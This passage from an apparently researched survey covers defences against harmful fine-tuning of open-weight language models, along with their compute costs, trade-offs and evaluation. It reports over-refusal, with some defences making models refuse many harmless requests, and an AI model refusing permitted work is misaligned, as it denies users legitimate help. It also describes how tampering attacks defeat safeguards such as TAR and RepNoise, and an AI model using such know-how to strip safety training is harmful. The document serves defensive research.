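With these methods, a customer with innocent data might destroy the model by accident, but this didn't happen in tests on clearly harmless data. Yi and colleagues trained three models on film reviews, news topics and school maths, and average accuracy with CTRAP was within a point of ordinary training on each task. The largest loss was in Qwen2-7B's maths accuracy, which was 57.5% instead of 60.5%. SEAM's results were similar, and SDD models improved slightly on the knowledge exam after training on ordinary chats.

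In a harder test, Wang and colleagues trained a SEAM model on 2,000 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous because they were about sensitive subjects. The model's general score rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before while still refusing 98% of unsafe ones.

Some customers have a few harmful examples in their data without knowing it. When 20% of the data was harmful, the SEAM model kept a general score of 50.8%, and its harmfulness was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. This is good for the customer, but it means the protection came from the model's resistance to harmful training rather than from its collapse. CTRAP may be riskier for such customers, and a firm that trains on unread chat logs could conceivably get back a damaged model. Yi and colleagues found that mixed data also activates the trap, only more slowly, and their main results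 for such data give harmful scores but not accuracy on the customer's task.

The people most at risk are probably those who need harmful text for a good purpose, such as a company training a model to recognise abusive posts. Providers can test a CTRAP or SEAM model on such tasks before offering it to customers, but someone who downloads the weights would discover any failure only after training.

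However, an attacker may be able to avoid the collapse. In *A Few Steps Further* (May 2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues kept training CTRAP and SDD models on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs. On Zephyr-7B at the highest learning rate, CTRAP's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its general accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, both defences ended almost exactly as harmful as the undefended model. Each result comes from one run, and the tests didn't include SEAM. Still, all three methods set up the trap around the released weights, and nothing keeps it in place as an attacker's training moves the model away from them.

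### Filtering the pretraining data

Harmful knowledge is harder to instil by fine-tuning if the model never learned it during pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they removed text about biological threats from the training data.

The filter first checks each document against a list of keywords. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. A small classifier can then check the rest and discard those that are actually about biological threats. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more keywords, which removed 8.4% of the main training data.

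O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the test that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance, so they dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the list of options. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version and showed no loss of general abilities.

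The attack trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The models still resisted the attack, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. These included circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its features on harmful text.

Ten thousand steps is not much for a determined attacker. Each attack took 17 hours on two GPUs and used less than 0.1% as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data. WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, which are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. The dangerous material itself should be harder to collect.

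Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work well together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, though a capable model might still help them understand and apply it.

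A further step, adding papers rewritten to include false biology to the training data, didn't help and often improved the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The false papers may have taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

### Filtering tokens, and suppression during pretraining

A document on a harmless subject can contain a few dangerous sentences. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the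 fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put the removed documents to use. After every 50 steps of normal pretraining, their method takes one step that raises the loss on the most medical documents. In November 2026 they reported how much medical text an attacker needs before the model predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does:

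| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13M tokens | 0.16M | 0.39M |
| 521 million | 0.12M | 0.18M | 1.58M |
| 1,030 million | 0.10M | 0.23M | 2.09M |

At the largest size, DETER required 20 times as much text as document filtering. It hardly reduced the model's performance on general text, but made it somewhat worse at biology questions.

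These amounts are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the measures, models and filters all differed. A model can probably learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns enough facts to answer questions about them. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and medical text is easy to find.

Developers already filter the training data of some biology models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open without many viral proteins. For open models in general, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but warns that researchers don't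 yet know which training text produces which abilities.

### Missing knowledge and suppressed behaviour

Harmless fine-tuning can help show whether knowledge is absent from a model or only suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia articles, which should teach them nothing about biological threats. The model with circuit breaking soon began to answer the dangerous questions again, so it must still have contained the knowledge. The filtered models didn't improve on these questions.

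Filtering works less well for harms that need no special knowledge. Two research groups removed toxic text from pretraining data in 2025, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small set of documents, but can become prone to insulting people or obeying harmful requests without those documents. A model may also need some exposure to toxic text to recognise and reject it. Rathi and Radford did not see this problem with medicine. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

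RepNoise is also limited because many BeaverTails questions concern insults, violence or petty crime, and a model that writes well can answer them without rare facts. Removing the knowledge behind such answers would remove much of the model's general ability. CTRAP and SEAM cause that loss on purpose once an attack begins.

| Kind of harm | What the model needs | Most suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
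| Specialised science, such as making a virus more dangerous | Facts from relatively few documents | Pretraining filters, possibly with suppression |
| Insults, harassment and propaganda | Ordinary language skills and willingness | Defences that preserve refusals |
| Malware and fraud | Skills that also have many legitimate uses | Defences that preserve refusals, or a collapse trap that survives long attacks |
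| Misuse of documents supplied in the prompt | Reading and reasoning | Refusal training or circuit breaking, with monitoring on hosted models |

A provider that keeps its weights private can benefit from the weakness of filtering. It can leave sensitive biology out of the model, store it in a separate database, and give the model access to that database only for trusted researchers.

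## What the defences cost in compute and ordinary accuracy

Filtering pretraining data adds less than 1% to the compute needed to train a model. Most other defences multiply the compute needed for the stage they change, and many also make the model less useful. Papers report compute in different units, but a rough count of passes through the model makes the figures easier to compare.

### Counting passes

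Ordinary training makes one forward pass, which gives the loss, and one backward pass, which gives the gradients, for each update. In adversarial training, every step of projected gradient descent (PGD) needs another such pair, as Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, point out. If the inner loop takes $K$ steps on a share $q$ of the batch, the cost relative to ordinary training is about

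$$1 + qK$$

Eight steps on a quarter of the batch take about $1 + 0.25 \times 8 = 3$ times as much compute as ordinary training. CAT takes ten steps on 8 of the 64 requests in each batch, so it takes an estimated 2.25 times as much. R2D2's search for adversarial text takes far more compute. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one update of Mistral 7B at 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2, although R2D2's batch was four times as large.

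The compute used by defences that simulate fine-tuning can be measured in gradients per update. Booster needs three and, according to Akram and colleagues, VaccineBooster needs about four, two on safe answers and two on harmful ones. PATCHER spreads 300 attack steps over 1,000 updates and makes two passes in each, so it averages $0.3 + 2 = 2.3$ gradients per update.

The formula overestimates the compute needed when the perturbation is at a late layer. The layers before it give the same output at every step, so they can run once and only the rest need repeating. If the attack perturbs the output of layer 24 in a 32-layer model, each inner step involves only eight layers, or a quarter of a pass. The example above then takes 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary training, instead of 3 times.

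Inner steps can also take less computation than full training passes because the attack doesn't need gradients for the weights. These gradients take roughly a third of the computation in a pass when all the weights are trained. FreeLB instead keeps the weight gradients from every inner step and averages them for the update, which avoids the final pass. This works because its attack and its training use the same loss. A targeted attack on a chat model uses the loss on a harmful answer, so its gradient can't be used to train the model to refuse.

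Adversarial training can slow a training run by less than the formula predicts. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on film reviews with three PGD steps. The formula predicts a fourfold increase in time, but training time rose only from 79.0 to 158.2 minutes on one dataset and from 38.2 to 69.0 on another. Loading data and updating the weights take the same time however many PGD steps there are, which may explain part of the gap.

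### Measured time and memory

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports the time and memory used by PATCHER and competing methods. Training updated all the weights of the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a batch size of four. Every method except TAR ran for 15,000 updates.

| Method | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) | Time predicted by counting passes |
|---|---|---|---|
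| Plain safety training | 1.00 | 35.0 | 1 |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 35.5 | 2 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54.3 | 3 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 70.6 | at least 1.4 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44.1 | 2.3 |
| PATCHER, parallel | 1.55 | 91.0 | – |

(The last column is a calculation from each method's design.)

The count is close for PATCHER and Booster but much too high for Vaccine. A developer can use it to judge whether a defence will double training compute or multiply it by ten, but not to choose between two similar methods.

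TAR's time is misleading because it covers only 250 updates, each with 64 attack steps. At the same speed, 15,000 updates would take 150 hours. TAR also needs twice as much memory as plain training, and the researchers repeatedly ran out of memory when they tried it on Llama-3-8B.

Parallel PATCHER finishes sooner than the ordinary version, but it uses a total of 91 GB of memory across separate GPUs. If it uses two GPUs for the whole run, it takes about 3.1 GPU-hours, compared with 2.25 for the ordinary version. It therefore suits a developer who is short of time and has spare GPUs.

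### One-time costs and costs on every job

All the methods in that table prepare the model once, before anyone fine-tunes it. Defences such as Lisa and the KL penalty instead add to the cost of every customer's job. If preparation takes $C$ extra GPU-hours and the alternative takes $c$ extra GPU-hours per job, the two cost the same after

$$N = C / c$$

jobs. A preparation that takes 100 extra GPU-hours costs as much as an extra 0.1 hours on each of 1,000 jobs. A provider that expects 10,000 jobs would spend 1,000 GPU-hours on the second option. It should only count jobs that use the same base model, because a new base model needs its own preparation.

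*Surgery* (2026), which introduces a defence of the same name that is applied during fine-tuning, reports timings for several per-job methods. Ordinary fine-tuning took 0.19 hours in these tests. SafeGrad, one of the methods timed, removes the part of the customer's gradient that conflicts with the gradient on safety data.

| Method | Extra time per job (hours) | Jobs that cost as much as 100 hours of preparation |
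|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.05 | 2,000 |
| Constrained loss on the first few tokens | 0.09 | about 1,110 |
| Lisa | 0.23 | about 430 |
| SafeGrad | 1.28 | about 80 |

(The last column assumes that both kinds of training run on the same hardware.)

These overheads depend heavily on the implementation. Lisa more than doubled the time here and added 51 GB of memory, whereas its developers measured 8.3% more time and about 3 GB. Lisa has to store a copy of the weights from the end of the previous phase, which is tiny with LoRA but large when every weight is trained. A provider should time a method on its own system before relying on a published figure.

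Antibody adds compute time both for an initial preparation and for each fine-tuning job. Nguyen and colleagues report that preparing Llama-2-7B takes 5.81 hours and that each job then takes an extra 0.20 hours. They describe the extra time per job as minimal, but over 30 jobs it adds up to 6 hours, more than the preparation took.

A reference model is often the part of a per-job defence that uses the most compute. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SafeGrad, measures compute as memory multiplied by time. Ordinary fine-tuning used 7.3 GB-hours and ended with a harmful score of 54.1. SafeGrad with a KL loss, which needs the original model's predictions, used 27.7 GB-hours and ended with a score of 4.4. A version without a reference model used 14.4 GB-hours and ended with a score of 11.7. Both versions were within a point of ordinary fine-tuning in accuracy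 on the customer's task.

Running the reference model before training can take much less compute than running it during training. An and colleagues processed about 8,000 maths examples with Qwen2.5-7B in 52 seconds on four GPUs, or 3.5 GPU-minutes. Their method needs only the probability each reference model assigns to the actual next token. A full KL penalty needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Storing these would take about a terabyte at 500 tokens per example, so recomputing them during training is usually more practical.

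Other methods avoid most of the extra passes. The Bayesian Data Scheduler, which gives doubtful examples less influence, stores one number per example and adds almost no time to a job, according to *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025). Repair takes a fixed amount of compute, however long the customer trains. *Q-realign* (2026) describes repairing the finished model while compressing it, which takes 1.4 GPU-hours for a 7B model. A defence that makes training take 50% longer adds less compute than this repair for jobs shorter than 2.8 GPU-hours and more for longer ones.

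### Three ways a model can become less useful

Papers often group several kinds of damage under "utility". Clean accuracy can fall before anyone fine-tunes the model, as it did with TAR. Fine-tuning accuracy can fall because the model no longer learns new tasks well. For example, a KL penalty prevented a model from learning redefined arithmetic operators. The model can also refuse more harmless requests, which these accuracy tests may not reveal.

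Booster's results show why a developer has to measure fine-tuning accuracy directly. The PATCHER paper tested defended models by fine-tuning them with rank-32 LoRA on a mixture of school maths and harmful examples. Maths accuracy was 16.0% after plain safety training, 29.1% with Vaccine, 16.6% with PATCHER and 8.0% with Booster. The paper suggests that a model trained to withstand weight changes may barely respond to LoRA's small updates. That could explain Booster's result, but PATCHER did no worse than plain safety training.

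The same models also scored differently on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after full fine-tuning on Alpaca's everyday instructions mixed with harmful examples. The model with plain safety training scored 35.7%, the PATCHER model 41.9% and the Booster model 14.6%. Guessing scores about 25%, so the Booster result suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required format.

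Repairs can reduce accuracy too. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested Safe LoRA on four tasks. Safe LoRA made fine-tuned Llama models safer but consistently less accurate. On one science task, it made a Qwen model less accurate and less safe.

Accuracy benchmarks easily miss extra refusals because their questions rarely resemble harmful requests. The usual test for these refusals is XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that two jailbreak defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also found more refusals on XSTest than on ordinary user requests across a range of jailbreak defences.

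Defences against harmful fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) compared several defences on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Mixing in safety examples gave the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, but the model refused 56.0% of harmless requests. With Lisa, the attack success rate was 1.5% and the model refused 21.2% of harmless requests. The paper's own method, Lookahead, also checks the safety examples at the weights the model is about to have. Its attack success rate was 1.0%, and the model refused 7.6% of harmless requests.

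A test's format can also hide refusals. Developers often run tests such as MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that a model can then do well on the test and still refuse most requests in a chat. Definitions of refusal also vary. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* counts partial refusals, whereas Tian and colleagues report them separately and count only full refusals in their main figure.

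### Why robustness might reduce accuracy

The best-known argument that robustness must reduce accuracy comes from image classification. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) consider a classifier that predicts a label of +1 or −1 from one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are 900 weak clues, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

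A single weak clue gives the right label only 54% of the time, but averaging all 900 shrinks the noise to about 0.033, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak clues.

An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.2 can move the average from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes this classifier almost always wrong. The same shift can't turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

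No classifier can maximise both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. To be right more than 95% of the time, it must sometimes trust the weak clues over the strong one. But an attacker can create the same conflict when the strong clue is correct, by shifting the weak clues to match the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier is wrong on a share $\delta$ of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most $19\delta$, however much training data it has. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

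Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two. In one example, the inputs are points on a line divided into narrow stripes with alternating labels, each as wide as the attacker's reach. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within reach of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

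Their training method, TRADES, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{x'} \mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x'))$$

where $x'$ is a perturbed version of the input $x$. The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second penalises predictions that change under attack. Here a larger $1/\lambda$ means a stronger defence.

Both examples depend on classes that overlap or touch. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the classes in common image datasets are separated. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, attacks usually change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, while images with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel. They prove that when classes are more than twice the attack size apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. They conclude that the loss of accuracy seen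 in practice comes from current training methods.

### Which assumptions hold for language models

These theories assume that a small perturbation never changes the right answer. But a harmless question about killing weeds can be worded almost exactly like a harmful one, and their embeddings may also be close. If the harmless question is within the attack's size limit of the harmful one, a model that refuses everything within that distance of the harmful question must refuse both. The theories therefore give good reason to expect a model to refuse more harmless requests after adversarial training. They give much less reason to expect worse results on history or algebra, since questions in those subjects aren't close to anything the model has to refuse.

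Adversarial training can even improve accuracy on language tasks. Zhu and colleagues raised BERT's average score on a standard set of tasks from 78.3 to 79.4 by perturbing embeddings during fine-tuning. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar benefit with images when training data was scarce, because the perturbed examples act as extra data. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, so the same effect may explain BERT's improvement.

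Such gains don't necessarily come with robustness. In Altinisik and colleagues' tests on one film-review dataset, perturbing embeddings raised accuracy from 93.5% to 93.8%, but the success rate of attacks that replace words also rose slightly, from 63.8% to 66.2%. Training on examples with replaced words lowered the attacks' success rate to between 49% and 60% but reduced accuracy to about 92.6%, which looks much more like the trade-off in images.

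The limit on the attack's size is the assumption that clearly fails for harmful fine-tuning, because an attacker who retrains the weights can keep training. Neither theorem therefore shows how much accuracy a defence must lose. The conflict here is between preventing harmful learning and allowing useful learning. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse this case directly in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. In their theory, the trade-off depends on how similar the safety data is to the original safety training data, how much the safety and task prompts overlap, and how sharply the safety loss rises as the weights change.

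*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improved models' reasoning without weakening their refusals. A provider that can train this way may not have to give up much accuracy for safety.

### Choosing a defence's strength from a trade-off curve

Most defences have a setting for their strength, such as $\lambda$ or the perturbation size. To choose it, a developer can train the model at several values and plot accuracy against resistance to attack. The plot should include the undefended model. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different settings, and some were less robust than the undefended model, while others were robust but useless.

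Zhang and colleagues' results for TRADES on CIFAR-10 show a typical curve:

| Strength ($1/\lambda$) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points gained under attack per point of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.5 |

(The last column compares each row with the one above it.)

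Increasing the strength reduces ordinary accuracy only a little at first, but much more at higher settings. A developer who values both kinds of accuracy equally would stop at a strength of about 3. By the same calculation, Huang and colleagues' results for Vaccine favour a perturbation size of 5 over 10, unless safety matters far more than task performance.

The curve is informative only if the task is hard enough. On MNIST's handwritten digits, which almost any classifier can identify, the same range of strengths in TRADES reduced clean accuracy by only 0.25 points. Film reviews may be similarly easy for a language model, so a provider should also plot the curve for a harder task such as maths.

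In practice, a provider can proceed as follows:

1. Decide the highest acceptable attack success rate and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before looking at any results.
2. Train at widely spaced strengths, then add values where the curve bends. Repeat the most promising runs, because a difference smaller than the variation between runs means little.
3. Draw separate curves for clean accuracy, fine-tuning accuracy and refusals of harmless requests. A single average could hide a large loss in one of them.
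4. Discard any setting that another setting beats on every measure, and note the compute each remaining one needs.
5. Choose the weakest setting that meets the safety limit, and test it again on new requests and new task data. The setting that looked best among several was probably also a little lucky.

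## Testing whether a defence holds

Accuracy and resistance figures mean little if the attack used to produce them is weak. RepNoise and TAR both did well in their developers' own tests, but Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the published models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and both failed after small changes to the tests. The retests used only fine-tuning, which both defences were designed to withstand. Each of the six steps below would have caught at least one of the problems that these researchers or later testers found.

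### 1. State who controls the training

A claim of resistance should specify who chooses the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and the training method. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer who expects a burglar to have an hour knows to look for a stronger safe.

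Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that TAR resists attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but their evidence supported a much narrower claim. They had already found that LoRA largely broke the defence, but only two of their 28 attacks used LoRA, and their main result was an average over all 28. Twenty of the attacks trained on the same dataset with different settings, so that dataset dominated the average. An attacker with open weights would use LoRA, whereas a fine-tuning service that never offers LoRA could ignore those two results. Researchers therefore need to specify who controls the fine-tuning when they claim that a defence holds.

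### 2. Use harmful data the defence has not seen

In RepNoise's original evaluation, 75.3% of the test examples also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. A model can pass such a test by learning how to respond to particular questions. BeaverTails repeats many questions with different answers, so a developer should split it by question instead of by row. At least one attack should also use a dataset from another source, since PATCHER's protection almost disappeared on the least familiar data.

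If a defence is supposed to remove knowledge, the developer should also fine-tune the model on harmless data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. When Qi and colleagues trained the RepNoise model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, which earlier researchers had identified as especially damaging to safety, it largely went back to answering harmful questions. Training TAR's biosecurity model on harmless text restored most of its accuracy on hazardous biology. These results show that neither defence had removed the knowledge. TAR's developers had seen no such recovery after training on economics texts, so developers should test with more than one harmless dataset.

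### 3. Vary the learning rate, the steps and the training method

One of the original attacks on TAR sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues changed only the learning rate schedule, the attack recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time. They found that the failed attacks had produced enormous gradients in the first few steps, which probably wrecked the model before it could learn anything. TAR seems to have relied partly on this instability, which people who train models routinely deal with. When an attack fails, a developer should find out why and design another that avoids the problem.

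The attack software also affects the result. RepNoise's developers had calculated the attacker's loss on every token, including the question and the padding added to short examples. The same attack broke the defence more consistently when run with a widely used trainer and a loss that counted only the answer. Errors in attack code usually make a defence look better, so nobody has much reason to look for them.

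A reasonable search covers full fine-tuning and LoRA, learning rates spaced a factor of ten apart, and runs from a few steps to at least a thousand.

### 4. Run several seeds and report the worst

The random seed determines, among other things, the order in which the model sees the training examples. RepNoise's code never shuffled them, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. TAR's code was supposed to shuffle them, but a software library could undo this without warning.

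Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different seeds. At the two higher learning rates, the worst RepNoise run was about as harmful as the undefended model. TAR's developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third brought accuracy on hazardous biology to about 45%. In the new tests, the most successful of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, compared with about 71% for the undefended model. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the original results were valid but happened to favour the defence.

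The number of seeds needed depends on how often the attack works. If it succeeds in 20% of runs, a single run misses the problem 80% of the time, five runs miss it 33% of the time ($0.8^5$) and ten runs miss it 11% of the time. An attacker can keep trying, so evaluators should report the worst run. An average is useful for judging accidental damage, because an ordinary customer usually trains only once.

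### 5. Measure ordinary ability alongside harm

TAR's developers had reported that accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell by 12.6 points, from 67.3% to 54.7%. On other tests, Qi and colleagues found much larger losses:

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
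| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model often wrote nonsense, even when asked questions as basic as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with more harmful requests than before, so a defence against one kind of harm had weakened its refusals of others.

The format of a test can hide knowledge too. An earlier version of the same TAR model scored close to chance on hazardous biology when the test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. It scored above 45% when the questions came in the usual chat format and a judge read the whole answer. Tamirisa and colleagues later found biology text in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, removed it and released a new model. The new model, whose results are in the table, didn't show this jump.

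### 6. Follow the whole run

Suppose one model stays safe for 400 steps of an attack and another fails at step 50. A test at step 500 would give both the same result. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore test models every 100 steps. Safety, $S(t)$, is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong at step $t$, and capability, $C(t)$, is its average accuracy on three ordinary tests. They multiply the two and add up the results over the run:

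$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. All the published scores are below 1, so they have evidently been divided by the number of steps, $T$.

For example, two models might be tested at steps 0, 250 and 500, each with a constant capability score of 0.6. The first has safety scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. Multiplying these by capability gives 0.42, 0.42 and 0.18. Joining the points with straight lines gives an average of 0.42 over the first half and 0.30 over the second, for an overall score of 0.36. The second model has safety scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and its overall score is 0.24. Both models start and end with the same safety scores, but the first scores higher overall because its safety drops later.

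Multiplying safety by capability at each step prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and useful at another. If a model were perfectly safe but useless for half the run, and fully capable but unsafe for the other half, its average safety and average capability would both be 0.5, but the integral of their product would be zero.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models with four attack datasets. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored highest at 0.358. A Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training (LAT) scored 0.321 and the undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. That gap is too small to count as evidence for LAT, since changing the batch size alone moved Llama 3.1's score by 0.022. TAR came last at 0.145. (The text of the paper gives 0.161.)

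The TAR result also shows a weakness in the measure. TAR's average safety score was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, while guessing among four options would get 25% right. Its capability score was 0.144, also worse than guessing. The model was probably failing to answer in the required format, which counts as safety on one test and incapability on the other. A model that guessed every answer would score about $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.19$, higher than TAR and nearly the same as Llama 3.2 1B.

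The integral also depends on how much biology a model knew at the start, which may partly explain why an undefended model came first. It is best read alongside the curves, because an attacker can stop at whichever step suits them, and a good average doesn't rule out a very bad result at one step.

### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

TamperTest runs a few fixed attacks. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the attack settings that do the most damage. It tests 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences.

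Of the nine kinds of tampering, two fine-tune the model on harmless text, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one attacks its internal representations without changing the weights. An optimiser ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, using earlier results to choose the next settings. Learning rates ranged from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ and runs lasted up to 1,024 steps. The representation attack used fixed settings because searching for them this way would have taken too much computation.

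GPT-4o-mini scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. Hossain and colleagues discarded every trial that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, by more than 10% of its starting value. Of the remaining trials, they kept the most harmful. Without this limit, the search can select a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to give useful answers. One such trial cut Qwen3-8B's exam accuracy from 59% to 18%.

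Every model's worst-case score was above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Specialised kinds of harmful data were often the most effective, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning did nearly as well. The strongest attack averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. Larger models were no safer. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

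Some models score lower because their answers are worse, not because they are safer. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Of the five published defences, only TAR clearly lowered the worst case, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 without the defence. Part of this gap came from formatting, because the TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses. When a language model regraded the answers by their content, the score rose only to 0.24. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

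The 10% limit is measured from each model's own starting point, so an attacked TAR model could pass with an exam score of about 0.16. Such a model would be of little use to anyone, including an attacker who wanted a capable harmful assistant.

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models. Booster, SDD and two others left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' exam accuracy to below 0.1 and still left their average harm score at 0.70 or higher. Some of these failures may come from the reimplementation. RSN-Tune showed no benefit in the preliminary checks, but its original code didn't either. The defences also ran with default settings from papers that had often used other models.

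After harmless fine-tuning, harmfulness scores averaged 0.35 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.26 for a version with CRL, a defence that groups the features of harmful prompts together. These scores probably overstate the harm from ordinary use, because each comes from the most harmful of 40 trials and ordinary users don't search for the most damaging settings.

### Defences built for modest threats

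Several of these methods were designed for a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore repeated the LoRA attack with only 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps in batches of 16, or up to about 1,000 examples, some 20 of them harmful. They tuned each defence's settings against the strongest attack of this kind, then searched for new attacks on the tuned defence.

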